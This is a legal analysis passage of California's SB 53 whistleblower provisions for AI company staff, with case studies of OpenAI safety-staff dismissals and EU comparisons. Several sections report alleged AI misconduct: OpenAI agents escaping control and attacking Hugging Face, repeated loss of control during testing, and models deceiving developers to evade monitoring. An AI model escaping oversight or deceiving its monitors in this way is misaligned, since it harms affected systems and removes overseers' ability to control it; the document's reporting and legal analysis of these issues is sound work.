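An employee also needs a connection to California to be protected. The Institute for Law & AI reads the Labor Code as covering only people whose employment contracts come under California law, which would leave out most of Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

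### Who may report what, and to whom

| Who reports | What the law lets her report | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | A catastrophic risk that specifically and substantially endangers public health or safety, or a breach of SB 53's duties on developers | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
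| Any employee, under section 1102.5 | A violation of law, including SB 53 | Any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation |
| Contractor | Nothing | None |

In either case the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows the danger or the violation.

SB 53 protects reports of danger only when they go to certain recipients. These do not include the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency to which developers report critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who tells that office about a lawful but catastrophic danger is therefore not protected by this provision, although she could report a violation there under section 1102.5. State legislators are also excluded, and Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt whether "a federal authority" includes members of Congress.

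Luskin also asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This matters less, because the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway, and the section elsewhere points employees to the California Attorney General's hotline.

A report of danger made inside the company is protected only if the person who receives it has authority over the employee reporting or is also a covered employee. A compliance officer with no safety role might meet neither condition. A court would probably protect the report anyway, since the Act tells judges to construe it liberally, but an employee can avoid the question by copying in her manager.

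### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. The ban on contracts goes beyond section 1102.5, which forbids only rules, regulations and policies. SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting ordinary violations of law, but this ban does not cover contracts with other staff.

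The ban would have had little effect on OpenAI's early 2024 exit agreement, which already let people give information to government agencies. A nondisparagement clause with an exception for the permitted recipients is still legal under SB 53. The Act also does not mention former employees, so someone who signs exit papers after her last day cannot be sure the ban applies to her.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice at work and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or give each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and get an acknowledgment. The annual notice is worth keeping, because it would make it hard for the company to argue that the employee was never covered.

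A large frontier developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused in a given report.

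The quarterly rule is probably the more valuable of the two. Managers can no longer keep a warning from the board indefinitely, and directors who have seen it cannot later claim they didn't know. But the Act does not say who should run the channel. The company's own lawyers could run it, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to find out who made a report. Identifying that person is easier if the company opens the channel only to covered employees, because fewer people could have made the report.

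### Suing over retaliation

The final Act kept the early bill's burden of proof. Once a covered employee shows that her report probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons anyway. Section 1102.6 sets the same burdens for claims under section 1102.5. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that an employee suing under those rules does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false.

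In a typical case, a company dismisses a researcher two weeks after she reports a danger and says her work was poor. The company can probably meet its burden if it has a year of critical reviews written before the report, but probably not if the first bad review came three days after it.

She can also ask a court for an injunction while the case continues. She needs to show only "reasonable cause" to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the employer can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If her equity vests monthly, getting back to work within weeks could be worth far more than a judgment three years later.

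The court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, and the Act preserves every other remedy in California law. Luskin complains that it does not spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and predicts expensive litigation over them, though she notes that employees in California can already sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note for employers, assumes that covered employees may recover damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin is probably right that the first plaintiffs will have to spend money establishing that they can. She also notes that the Act permits arbitration agreements, so some of them may have to make their case in private arbitration.

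Under Section 1107.2, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. This seems to stop a fall in share prices from counting towards the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, because the chapter mentions property loss only in its definitions. On that reading, an employee who lost unvested equity through a retaliatory dismissal could still ask for its value. The San Francisco Public Press gave the section a less natural reading, that it limits what a whistleblower can sue for when a company's share price falls.

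### What the Attorney General does with reports

The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The public cannot obtain the employee's report through a records request. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised and combined information each year about the reports reviewed. If only two or three people have come forward, the Attorney General may not be able to say much without identifying them.

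The Act does not require the Attorney General to act on a report. The Institute for Law & AI finds that he has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the risks reported. A release might therefore go ahead even if a researcher persuades him that it is dangerous.

In Transformer, Ganz and Koch cited a survey in which no employee of a frontier company was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The unanimity is striking, even though people who answer a survey from a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than their colleagues. The Attorney General's office had already announced by then that it was hiring an AI expert.

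### A safety researcher reports a model evading control

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of their escape in the preceding weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

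Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI had noticed those signs in June and told the Attorney General. She would be a covered employee, and the Attorney General is a permitted recipient. To be protected, she must also have reasonably believed that the model's escape created a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

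She would probably have met this test. She knew that the models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and the target could have been a hospital system or a bank. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state later said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's finding does not weaken her case, because a developer mostly has to report harm that has already happened, while a covered employee can report a risk.

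She may also have had a violation to report. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He sued under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53, but section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported a breach of the unfair competition statute. She should report both the danger and any false statement she knows of, so that her protection does not depend on a judge agreeing with her about how much harm could have occurred.

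### A salesperson reports a false statement in the safety framework

A salesperson reads in his company's published framework that outside experts test every model before release. He knows from a client meeting that they did not test the latest one, and he reports this to the Attorney General.

The law protects him, though he is not a covered employee. A large frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, so he is reporting a violation of state law. Section 1107.1 confirms that employees outside the covered class keep their rights under section 1102.5. If the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith, it did not break the rule, but he is still protected if he had reasonable cause to believe it did.

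He would be in a much worse position if he had reported only that the new model was too dangerous to sell, because the law protects only covered employees who report danger. He also isn't guaranteed access to the anonymous channel. The Institute for Law & AI thinks all employees can most likely use it to report violations, but companies decide who can log in.

### A contractor tests models

Suppose a woman works for a small firm that a frontier developer pays to test its models by attacking them. She finds that one model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the developer ignores her warning. If she goes to the Attorney General and the developer cancels the firm's contract, SB 53 gives her no claim, because she is not the developer's employee and her own employer is probably not a frontier developer. The developer may also forbid her by contract to report the danger.

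She can use the Office of Emergency Services' form for members of the public if a critical safety incident has occurred. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review hers. Using the form does not protect her from retaliation.

A contractor who works inside the developer's own offices has better prospects. California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A company that builds AI models would struggle to show this about testing them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their contractors' practices as well as their own, because of the state's broad definition of "employee" and its rules on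 joint employers. But the contractor would have to win the argument about her status before she could try to prove retaliation.

### An employee fears a cyberattack directed by a human

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if it happens with no meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the Act does not cover attacks a human directs, however large they are. For example, if a covered employee believes that criminals could use her company's model to shut down a port and cause $3 billion in damage, the damage is large enough to qualify, but on that reading the Act does not cover the attack if the criminals direct it.

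This is right for a criminal who guides the model through each step. It is less certain for one who types a single instruction and leaves hundreds of agents to choose targets and break in. A person has directed that attack, but it is hard to call this "meaningful" supervision. As agents work for longer on their own, more of the attacks people worry about will be of the second kind.

The Act treats weapons differently, since expert help with a biological weapon counts even if a human is in charge throughout. The $1 billion threshold would have excluded nearly all ordinary crime from a rule covering human-directed hacking, though legislators may have thought such a rule would cover too much of it.

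The employee could also report that her company broke its framework, if the company promised there to test for cyberattacks by criminals and then skipped the test. The company might answer that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and that a promise about human-directed attacks is not legally part of it. Nobody knows how a court would decide. If the company made no such promise and no false statement about the risk, SB 53 probably does not protect her.

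### An employee goes to a journalist

SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who tells a reporter that his company is about to release a model that could help kill thousands of people, even if he has the test results and is right. Journalists are not on the law's list of recipients, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 makes an exception for emergencies. His employer may dismiss him, and may also sue him if he has disclosed confidential information.

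Going to the Attorney General first helps him only a little. The company still can't legally punish him for that report, but it can say it dismissed him for talking to the press, and it would have good evidence. To keep his protection, he has to report only to the permitted recipients, even when they do nothing.

### Fifty people in one incident

The threshold has attracted the most criticism. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it, and that New York already protects reports of significant harm to a single person. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a problem would cause.

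Rosenberg overstates the difficulty. The employee has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, not that they will happen. A researcher who finds that a model can help design a pathogen will have little trouble meeting that threshold, because an engineered epidemic would be expected to harm more than 50 people.

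The requirement of a single incident is harder to defend. A chatbot that encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves could contribute to hundreds of separate deaths over several years. An employee's report of this would fail the test however good her evidence, and the harm would probably not fit any of the three listed causes either.

A high threshold makes sense for the duties on companies, since it keeps them from having to write plans for every minor fault, but it makes less sense as a rule about whom a company may dismiss. Protecting someone who reports 20 likely deaths puts almost no burden on the developer unless it wants to punish that person.

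The exclusion for lawful federal activity could matter more over time, as the armed forces adopt these models. Luskin cites the nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful and made many people ill. An AI company employee who foresaw similar harm from a lawful military use of the company's model could not rely on the danger provision.

### The unclear class of covered employees

On a broad reading, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a large share of an AI company's staff. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of information security. Theft of model weights that causes property loss is a critical safety incident, so anyone who protects the company's data is in some sense addressing that risk. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or even just its members who work on catastrophic risks. A governance researcher like Daniel Kokotajlo could be covered or excluded.

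Limiting SB 53's protections to employees responsible for handling safety risks has some justification. These employees are the most likely to understand the risks, so their reports should be better informed. The bill's sponsors also accepted the limit partly to protect companies' trade secrets, but confidential reports to the Attorney General pose only a modest threat to those secrets.

The uncertainty about who is covered is a bigger problem than the limit on coverage. An engineer has to decide whether she is covered before she reports, and if she guesses wrong she could lose her job. Her employer can wait until afterwards to argue about her duties. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered, which is a sensible reading because judges must construe the statute liberally. Companies could easily remove much of the doubt by telling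 each employee whether they consider her covered.

### Reasonable cause and good faith

An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee with an honest but poorly founded concern may therefore use the channel, yet have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company works out who she is and dismisses her.

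Luskin writes that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by requiring more than a good-faith belief. But the railway and civil service statutes already differ on this point, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) cites an Illinois law that uses good faith. SB 53 took its standard from section 1102.5, and LawAI calls that standard generally friendly to whistleblowers.

The good-faith and reasonable-cause standards lead to different results only when someone is sincere but unreasonable. For example, an engineer might panic over a log that shows a model copying itself, without noticing that the file is labelled as a simulation. She would be acting in good faith, but her colleagues would say she had no reasonable cause. A researcher whose tests show a real danger meets both standards, even if the company's other experts disagree with her.

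The AI Whistleblower Initiative praised Governor Newsom's expert group for asking only for good faith. Reasonable cause seems a fair requirement for reports to outsiders, and it partly answers Joshua Achiam's worry that employees would act on their own mistaken judgement. But it is too strict for the anonymous channel. The company loses nothing if an employee sends it a mistaken report in confidence, and it should want to hear from people who are unsure.

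### The $10,000 penalty

SB 53 left the maximum penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower at $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 roughly every ten minutes. Other breaches of SB 53, such as publishing a false statement or failing to report an incident, can cost a large developer up to $1 million each.

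Even the smaller sum may not always be available. The penalty is in section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 has none of its own. An employee punished for reporting a danger that broke no law might have to argue that the penalty applies to her case.

Lawsuits are a substantial threat to companies, and the usual argument is that they will deter companies more than fines. An AI researcher's lost pay and equity can run into millions of dollars, and the company may have to pay her lawyers and take her back. It would also have to hand over internal messages about its safety practices, which it might dislike even more. But she has to be willing to sue a very rich company, perhaps for years. A larger penalty that the state could seek itself would put less of the burden on her.

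### Public disclosure in California and the European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects some people who go to the press. Under Article 15, they are protected if the authorities fail to act in time, if there is imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would be unsafe. OpenAI acknowledges these conditions in its European appendix.

An employee may report to the authority directly or report to her employer first. The authority normally has three months to give her feedback, or six in justified cases. She may go public without reporting to the authority if a report there has little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

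These conditions are stricter than the Right to Warn letter's. If her company missed its deadline, Eve, the employee in William Saunders's example, would also have to try an authority before going to a reporter, unless one of the exceptions applied.

The directive is narrower than SB 53 in that it protects only reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, not reports of lawful dangers. The EU's AI Act reduces this gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its Article 87 applies the directive to breaches of the Act, so a developer that ignores a serious danger in its model may be committing a breach that an employee can report. Unlike SB 53, the directive protects contractors, as well as whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

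Suppose two engineers at the same company, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, discover that it is about to release a model that can plan attacks on water systems, in breach of its legal duties in both places. Each tells the authorities, who do nothing. If both engineers then gave a newspaper the information needed to reveal the breach, only the engineer in Dublin would have legal protection.

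The EU's conditions do not rule out the dangerous leaks that Achiam feared, and California's stricter rule does more to discourage them. But confidential reporting is an adequate substitute for going public only if the recipient can act on the report, and the California Attorney General has no clear power to stop a release that is dangerous but legal. Under SB 53, an employee can report such a release to him, but the law gives her nowhere else to take her concern if he cannot help.

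### How people have used the law

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 was publicly known by December 2026. The closest case is Devin Kim's suit against xAI. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim, an engineer, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in its Grok chatbot. He says xAI fired him shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leadership.

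xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, more than three months before the new sections took effect, so he will probably have to rely on older law. Even a year later, SB 53 might not have helped him much. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) describes his warnings as concerning discrimination and risks to public safety. Discrimination is not a catastrophic risk, and the safety risks would have had to reach the Act's threshold.

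Employees may have used the law without anyone outside the government knowing, since their reports are confidential. California's Attorney General announced his suit against OpenAI on 15 November 2026 in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI, but does not attribute it to a report under SB 53. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of its incidents, the sort of information an employee could give him.

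The state may soon give employees more to report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. In November the state went further and recommended mandatory safety standards, wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The main proposals do not concern whistleblowers, but if legislators turn them into legal duties, section 1102.5 will automatically protect any employee who reports a breach, including the salesperson and everyone else outside the covered class.

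## When dismissing safety staff counts as retaliation

No court has applied SB 53's whistleblower sections, so the best way to judge them is to test them against real dismissals. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. Around 1 October that year, it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All four dispute the company's account.

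### What an employee has to prove

An employee who sues for retaliation in California has to establish three facts:

1. She made a protected disclosure. She told a permitted recipient something that she had reasonable cause to believe showed a violation of law or, if SB 53 covers her, a catastrophic danger.
2. Her employer took an adverse action against her, such as dismissal.
3. The disclosure contributed to the employer's decision. It does not have to be the main reason.

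A dismissal is an adverse action, so the parties usually argue about whether the disclosure was protected and whether it led to the dismissal. Managers seldom write down that they are firing someone because she complained, so employees mostly have to prove the link indirectly. They can point to a short gap between the report and the dismissal, to colleagues who kept their jobs after doing what the employee was supposedly fired for, or to the employer's changing explanations. Section 1102.5 also protects people who have not reported anything yet, because it forbids an employer to punish someone it believes "may disclose" a violation.

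The employer can argue that the employee never made a protected disclosure, or that the people who dismissed her did not know about it. If those arguments fail, it can still win by proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge who thinks this only 60% likely should still find for her.

A dismissal can be unjust without being retaliation. Under at-will employment, a company can dismiss someone over an accusation that turns out to be false, as long as the real reason is not one the law forbids.

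### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI dismissed the executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The Wall Street Journal article they cite identifies the product as "adult mode", which was to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

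She would first have to show that she made a protected disclosure. She seems to have raised her objections inside the company, which section 1102.5 allows, but she would also need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking a law or about to break one. She could probably name a statute if she warned that children would get past the age checks and receive sexual material, but not if she argued only that the product was unwise. SB 53 had just come into force, but its danger provision would not have helped her, because erotic chat is not one of the listed causes of catastrophic risk.

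OpenAI's own policy may have promised her more if she objected after 12 January, when the company widened its definition of a safety concern.

The timing helps her a little, because a gap of a few weeks between her objection and her dismissal is short enough for a court to consider it as evidence of retaliation. But a safety executive's job includes objecting to launches, so almost any dismissal date would have come soon after an objection.

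The discrimination charge could be genuine, and it would be wrong to assume that somebody invented it for convenience. An employer has to take such a complaint seriously whoever the accused is. A court would ask when the colleague complained, whether the people who judged his complaint had also argued with her about the launch, and what OpenAI did to other managers after similar findings. Without that evidence, outsiders have no good way to choose between the two accounts.

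Sayidali and colleagues doubt that the dismissed employee could prove retaliation, and they want a stronger federal law. One of them, Koch, leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative. California's rules are somewhat more favorable to her than they suggest. If she showed that a protected objection contributed to her dismissal, she would not have to disprove the discrimination charge. OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over that charge even if she had not objected. But they are right that retaliation would be hard to prove in practice, because OpenAI holds the messages that would show why it acted, and she could probably get them only by suing.

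### OpenAI's case against the three researchers

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said then that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work". On 9 October, the day after the researchers published a reply, OpenAI added that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face break-in or to the researchers' dealings with METR, the AI evaluation group.

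OpenAI did not tell Forlini what the specific violations were. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. According to Constantin, it found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

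If these reports are right, OpenAI's complaint was understandable. Details of its infrastructure could help a competitor or an attacker, and a company cannot check what its staff shared in messages that no longer exist. But many people who care about security routinely use disappearing messages, so the researchers' use of them does not show that they gave away a secret.

### What the researchers say

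Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They write that OpenAI used to encourage its safety staff to consult independent experts. If conduct the company considered normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, they argue, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

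Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently. The three write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

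Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Separately, he was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can check what a model is planning by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Koch and his co-authors quote him as saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

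Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

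The three also deny rumours that they leaked to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article undermined their own work on an agreement between companies. They had also heard allegations about a board-level memo someone had shared, and they write that OpenAI never raised this with them.

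Constantin reports that they deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Their letter is more carefully worded, saying that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the company's policies "as they then stood" and that Balesni "took care to remove sensitive details". This wording allows for an honest disagreement about which details were sensitive.

OpenAI's account and Korbak's may also conflict less than they seem to. The company could have wanted him to work with METR and still objected to a particular document he sent or an app he used. Wang's case is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statements, in which the company describes the three together and refers to a pattern. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her over an accident she reported herself.

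Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, see a plain contradiction. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed the employee who was its contact with one of them. The contradiction is less complete than they suggest, because a company can invite auditors in and still insist on controlling what each employee tells them. But if OpenAI was still writing the rules, it would have been fairer to warn people before dismissing them. The company had also given METR and Redwood only six days for their investigation, and critics complained then about the lack of time and access. An employee trying to make the audit work under those conditions would have had good reason to talk to the auditors a lot.

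Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that his discussions with outside researchers were normal at the company, and according to Mowshowitz, several dozen former colleagues agreed. OpenAI's informal customs may well have been looser than its written rules for years. An employee who follows the customs risks dismissal if the company later enforces the rules.

### Whether the law protects talking to an evaluator

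No court has decided whether SB 53 protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator. Within days of the dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that Californian whistleblowers are generally protected when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press (quoted in Nolan). He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and he thought there probably should not be one.

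Bullock had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. He stressed that the lack of legal protection did not make it right for OpenAI to dismiss them. His view deserves some weight because he has argued elsewhere for stronger protection of AI whistleblowers.

The text of SB 53 supports him, though this is a reading of the statute and not a ruling. Legislators narrowed the law to specialists, and Korbak, Balesni and Wang would probably count as covered employees. The Act's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and Korbak and Balesni both worked on keeping models monitorable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

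But METR and Redwood are not on the law's list of recipients. They are private groups, so they are not the Attorney General or a federal authority. An internal recipient must have authority over the employee or be a covered employee, and an outside auditor meets neither condition, even if the company invited it in.

Korbak argues that talking to METR was his job, but that alone would not make what he told METR a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 protects a report even if making it is part of the employee's duties, but only if it goes to a permitted recipient. His argument is a good answer to the charge of misconduct, but it would matter in court only if he could first show that he had made a protected disclosure.

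If an employee sent the same warning to METR and the California Attorney General, the message to METR would still be unprotected. As with a leak to a journalist, OpenAI could say that it dismissed the employee for that message, and it would have a strong defence if it routinely dismisses people who send confidential files to outsiders.

The three might have a better claim based on what they said inside the company. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. For example, if Balesni told an executive with authority over him that less monitorable models created a catastrophic risk, that conversation would be protected as long as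 he had reasonable cause to believe it.

A lawyer would need to tie the general charge to a specific warning, made to a specific person on a specific date, and show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. The researchers do not describe such a warning in their letter. They mostly defend their contacts with outsiders, which the law does not protect. They may not have been trying to build a legal case, since they wrote to OpenAI's overseers about the company's culture and did not ask for their jobs back.

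California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals. If OpenAI had dismissed anyone because it feared they would talk to him, section 1102.5 would apply even if they never did. None of the three has said this happened, and the timing is not evidence that it did.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of the three had sued. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed adding whistleblower protections to the annual defence bill, but these might not have helped the three much. The protections were nearly identical to those in Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which does not cover reports to private evaluators.

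### An independent expert body

The Right to Warn signers asked, in their second principle, for an anonymous way to report concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The law still provides no such channel. METR could plausibly be that organisation, since OpenAI itself chose it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

The principle would not have fitted the October case exactly, because Korbak worked with METR openly as part of his job rather than sending it anonymous complaints. Some of what OpenAI objected to may also have been technical detail about its infrastructure. William Saunders, one of the letter's signers, would probably have considered such detail a trade secret and therefore not covered by the letter's third principle, on open criticism.

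In 2026 the three researchers made a more modest request, that OpenAI keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access and state clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI could do both without letting anyone complain to an outsider against its wishes. A page of rules on which documents and apps staff may use with METR would have removed much of the uncertainty the three describe.

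In the comment Nolan quotes, Bullock did not explain why the law should leave out disclosures to safety organisations, but there are good reasons for caution. Legislators would have to define a safety organisation, or anyone could start a group that qualified. A private group also has no general legal duty to protect an unrelated company's secrets, and its researchers may later work for a competitor. The case for including such groups is that government agencies often lack the expertise to judge a warning about a frontier model.

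A list of approved evaluators who are legally bound to confidentiality would address most of these worries. California's November 2026 proposal for independent testing might produce such a list if legislators adopt it. They could then add the testers to the permitted recipients with a one-sentence amendment.

### The letter from House Democrats

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote after the first reports that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and nineteen other House Democrats sent Altman eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

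The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". That may be fair in ordinary speech, but Bullock's point still applies, because someone Congress considers a whistleblower may have no protection in court. Casar had also taken a side before the researchers had commented publicly. His questions were better than his first reaction, because answers to them would settle most of what outsiders do not know.

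The lawmakers also raised an earlier episode that fits the legal test much better. They wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

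An employee who gives such a warning to a superior has used a permitted channel. If she was responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believed that the danger met SB 53's threshold, the company could not lawfully dismiss her for the warning. But the law would not have required the executives to act on it. According to the lawmakers, the warning reached the right people but did not prevent the break-in.

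### Staff who criticise their employers openly

The dismissals happened in a year when AI company employees were criticising their employers more openly than before. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the Pacing the Frontier petition, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). The three researchers, who credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", say 394 of the backers were from OpenAI. In 2024, only four current OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter, all anonymously.

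Employees have also changed what their companies do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. Staff told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with legislators. The company also backed a California auditing bill at the last moment. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

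This is good evidence that AI companies do not now punish all dissent. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has "a lot of debate" internally "and that's a good thing". The three researchers think the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, but the researchers had left by then and have an interest in saying so.

The open campaigning and the October dismissals are compatible because they mostly involve different kinds of speech. People who sign a petition or criticise a donation are giving opinions about public facts, whereas OpenAI says it dismissed the three over sensitive information. OpenAI's policies make roughly the same distinction, as did Joshua Achiam in his 2024 criticism of the Right to Warn letter.

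The researchers were able to criticise OpenAI in public a week after it dismissed them. Under the exit release OpenAI was using in early 2024, they would have had one week to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. In this respect they were clearly better off than people who left two years earlier. Their case is much weaker evidence about SB 53, because they did not use the channels it protects. Two disputed episodes also can't show how common retaliation is, because less visible forms, such as a manager quietly giving a critic less interesting work, don't make the news.

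Curi attributes much of the staff's influence to scarcity. The best researchers are so hard to replace that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that dismissed hundreds of petitioners would badly damage itself. A programme manager or junior tester acting alone has far less bargaining power and depends much more on the law. A contractor has even less bargaining power, and SB 53 does not protect contractors.
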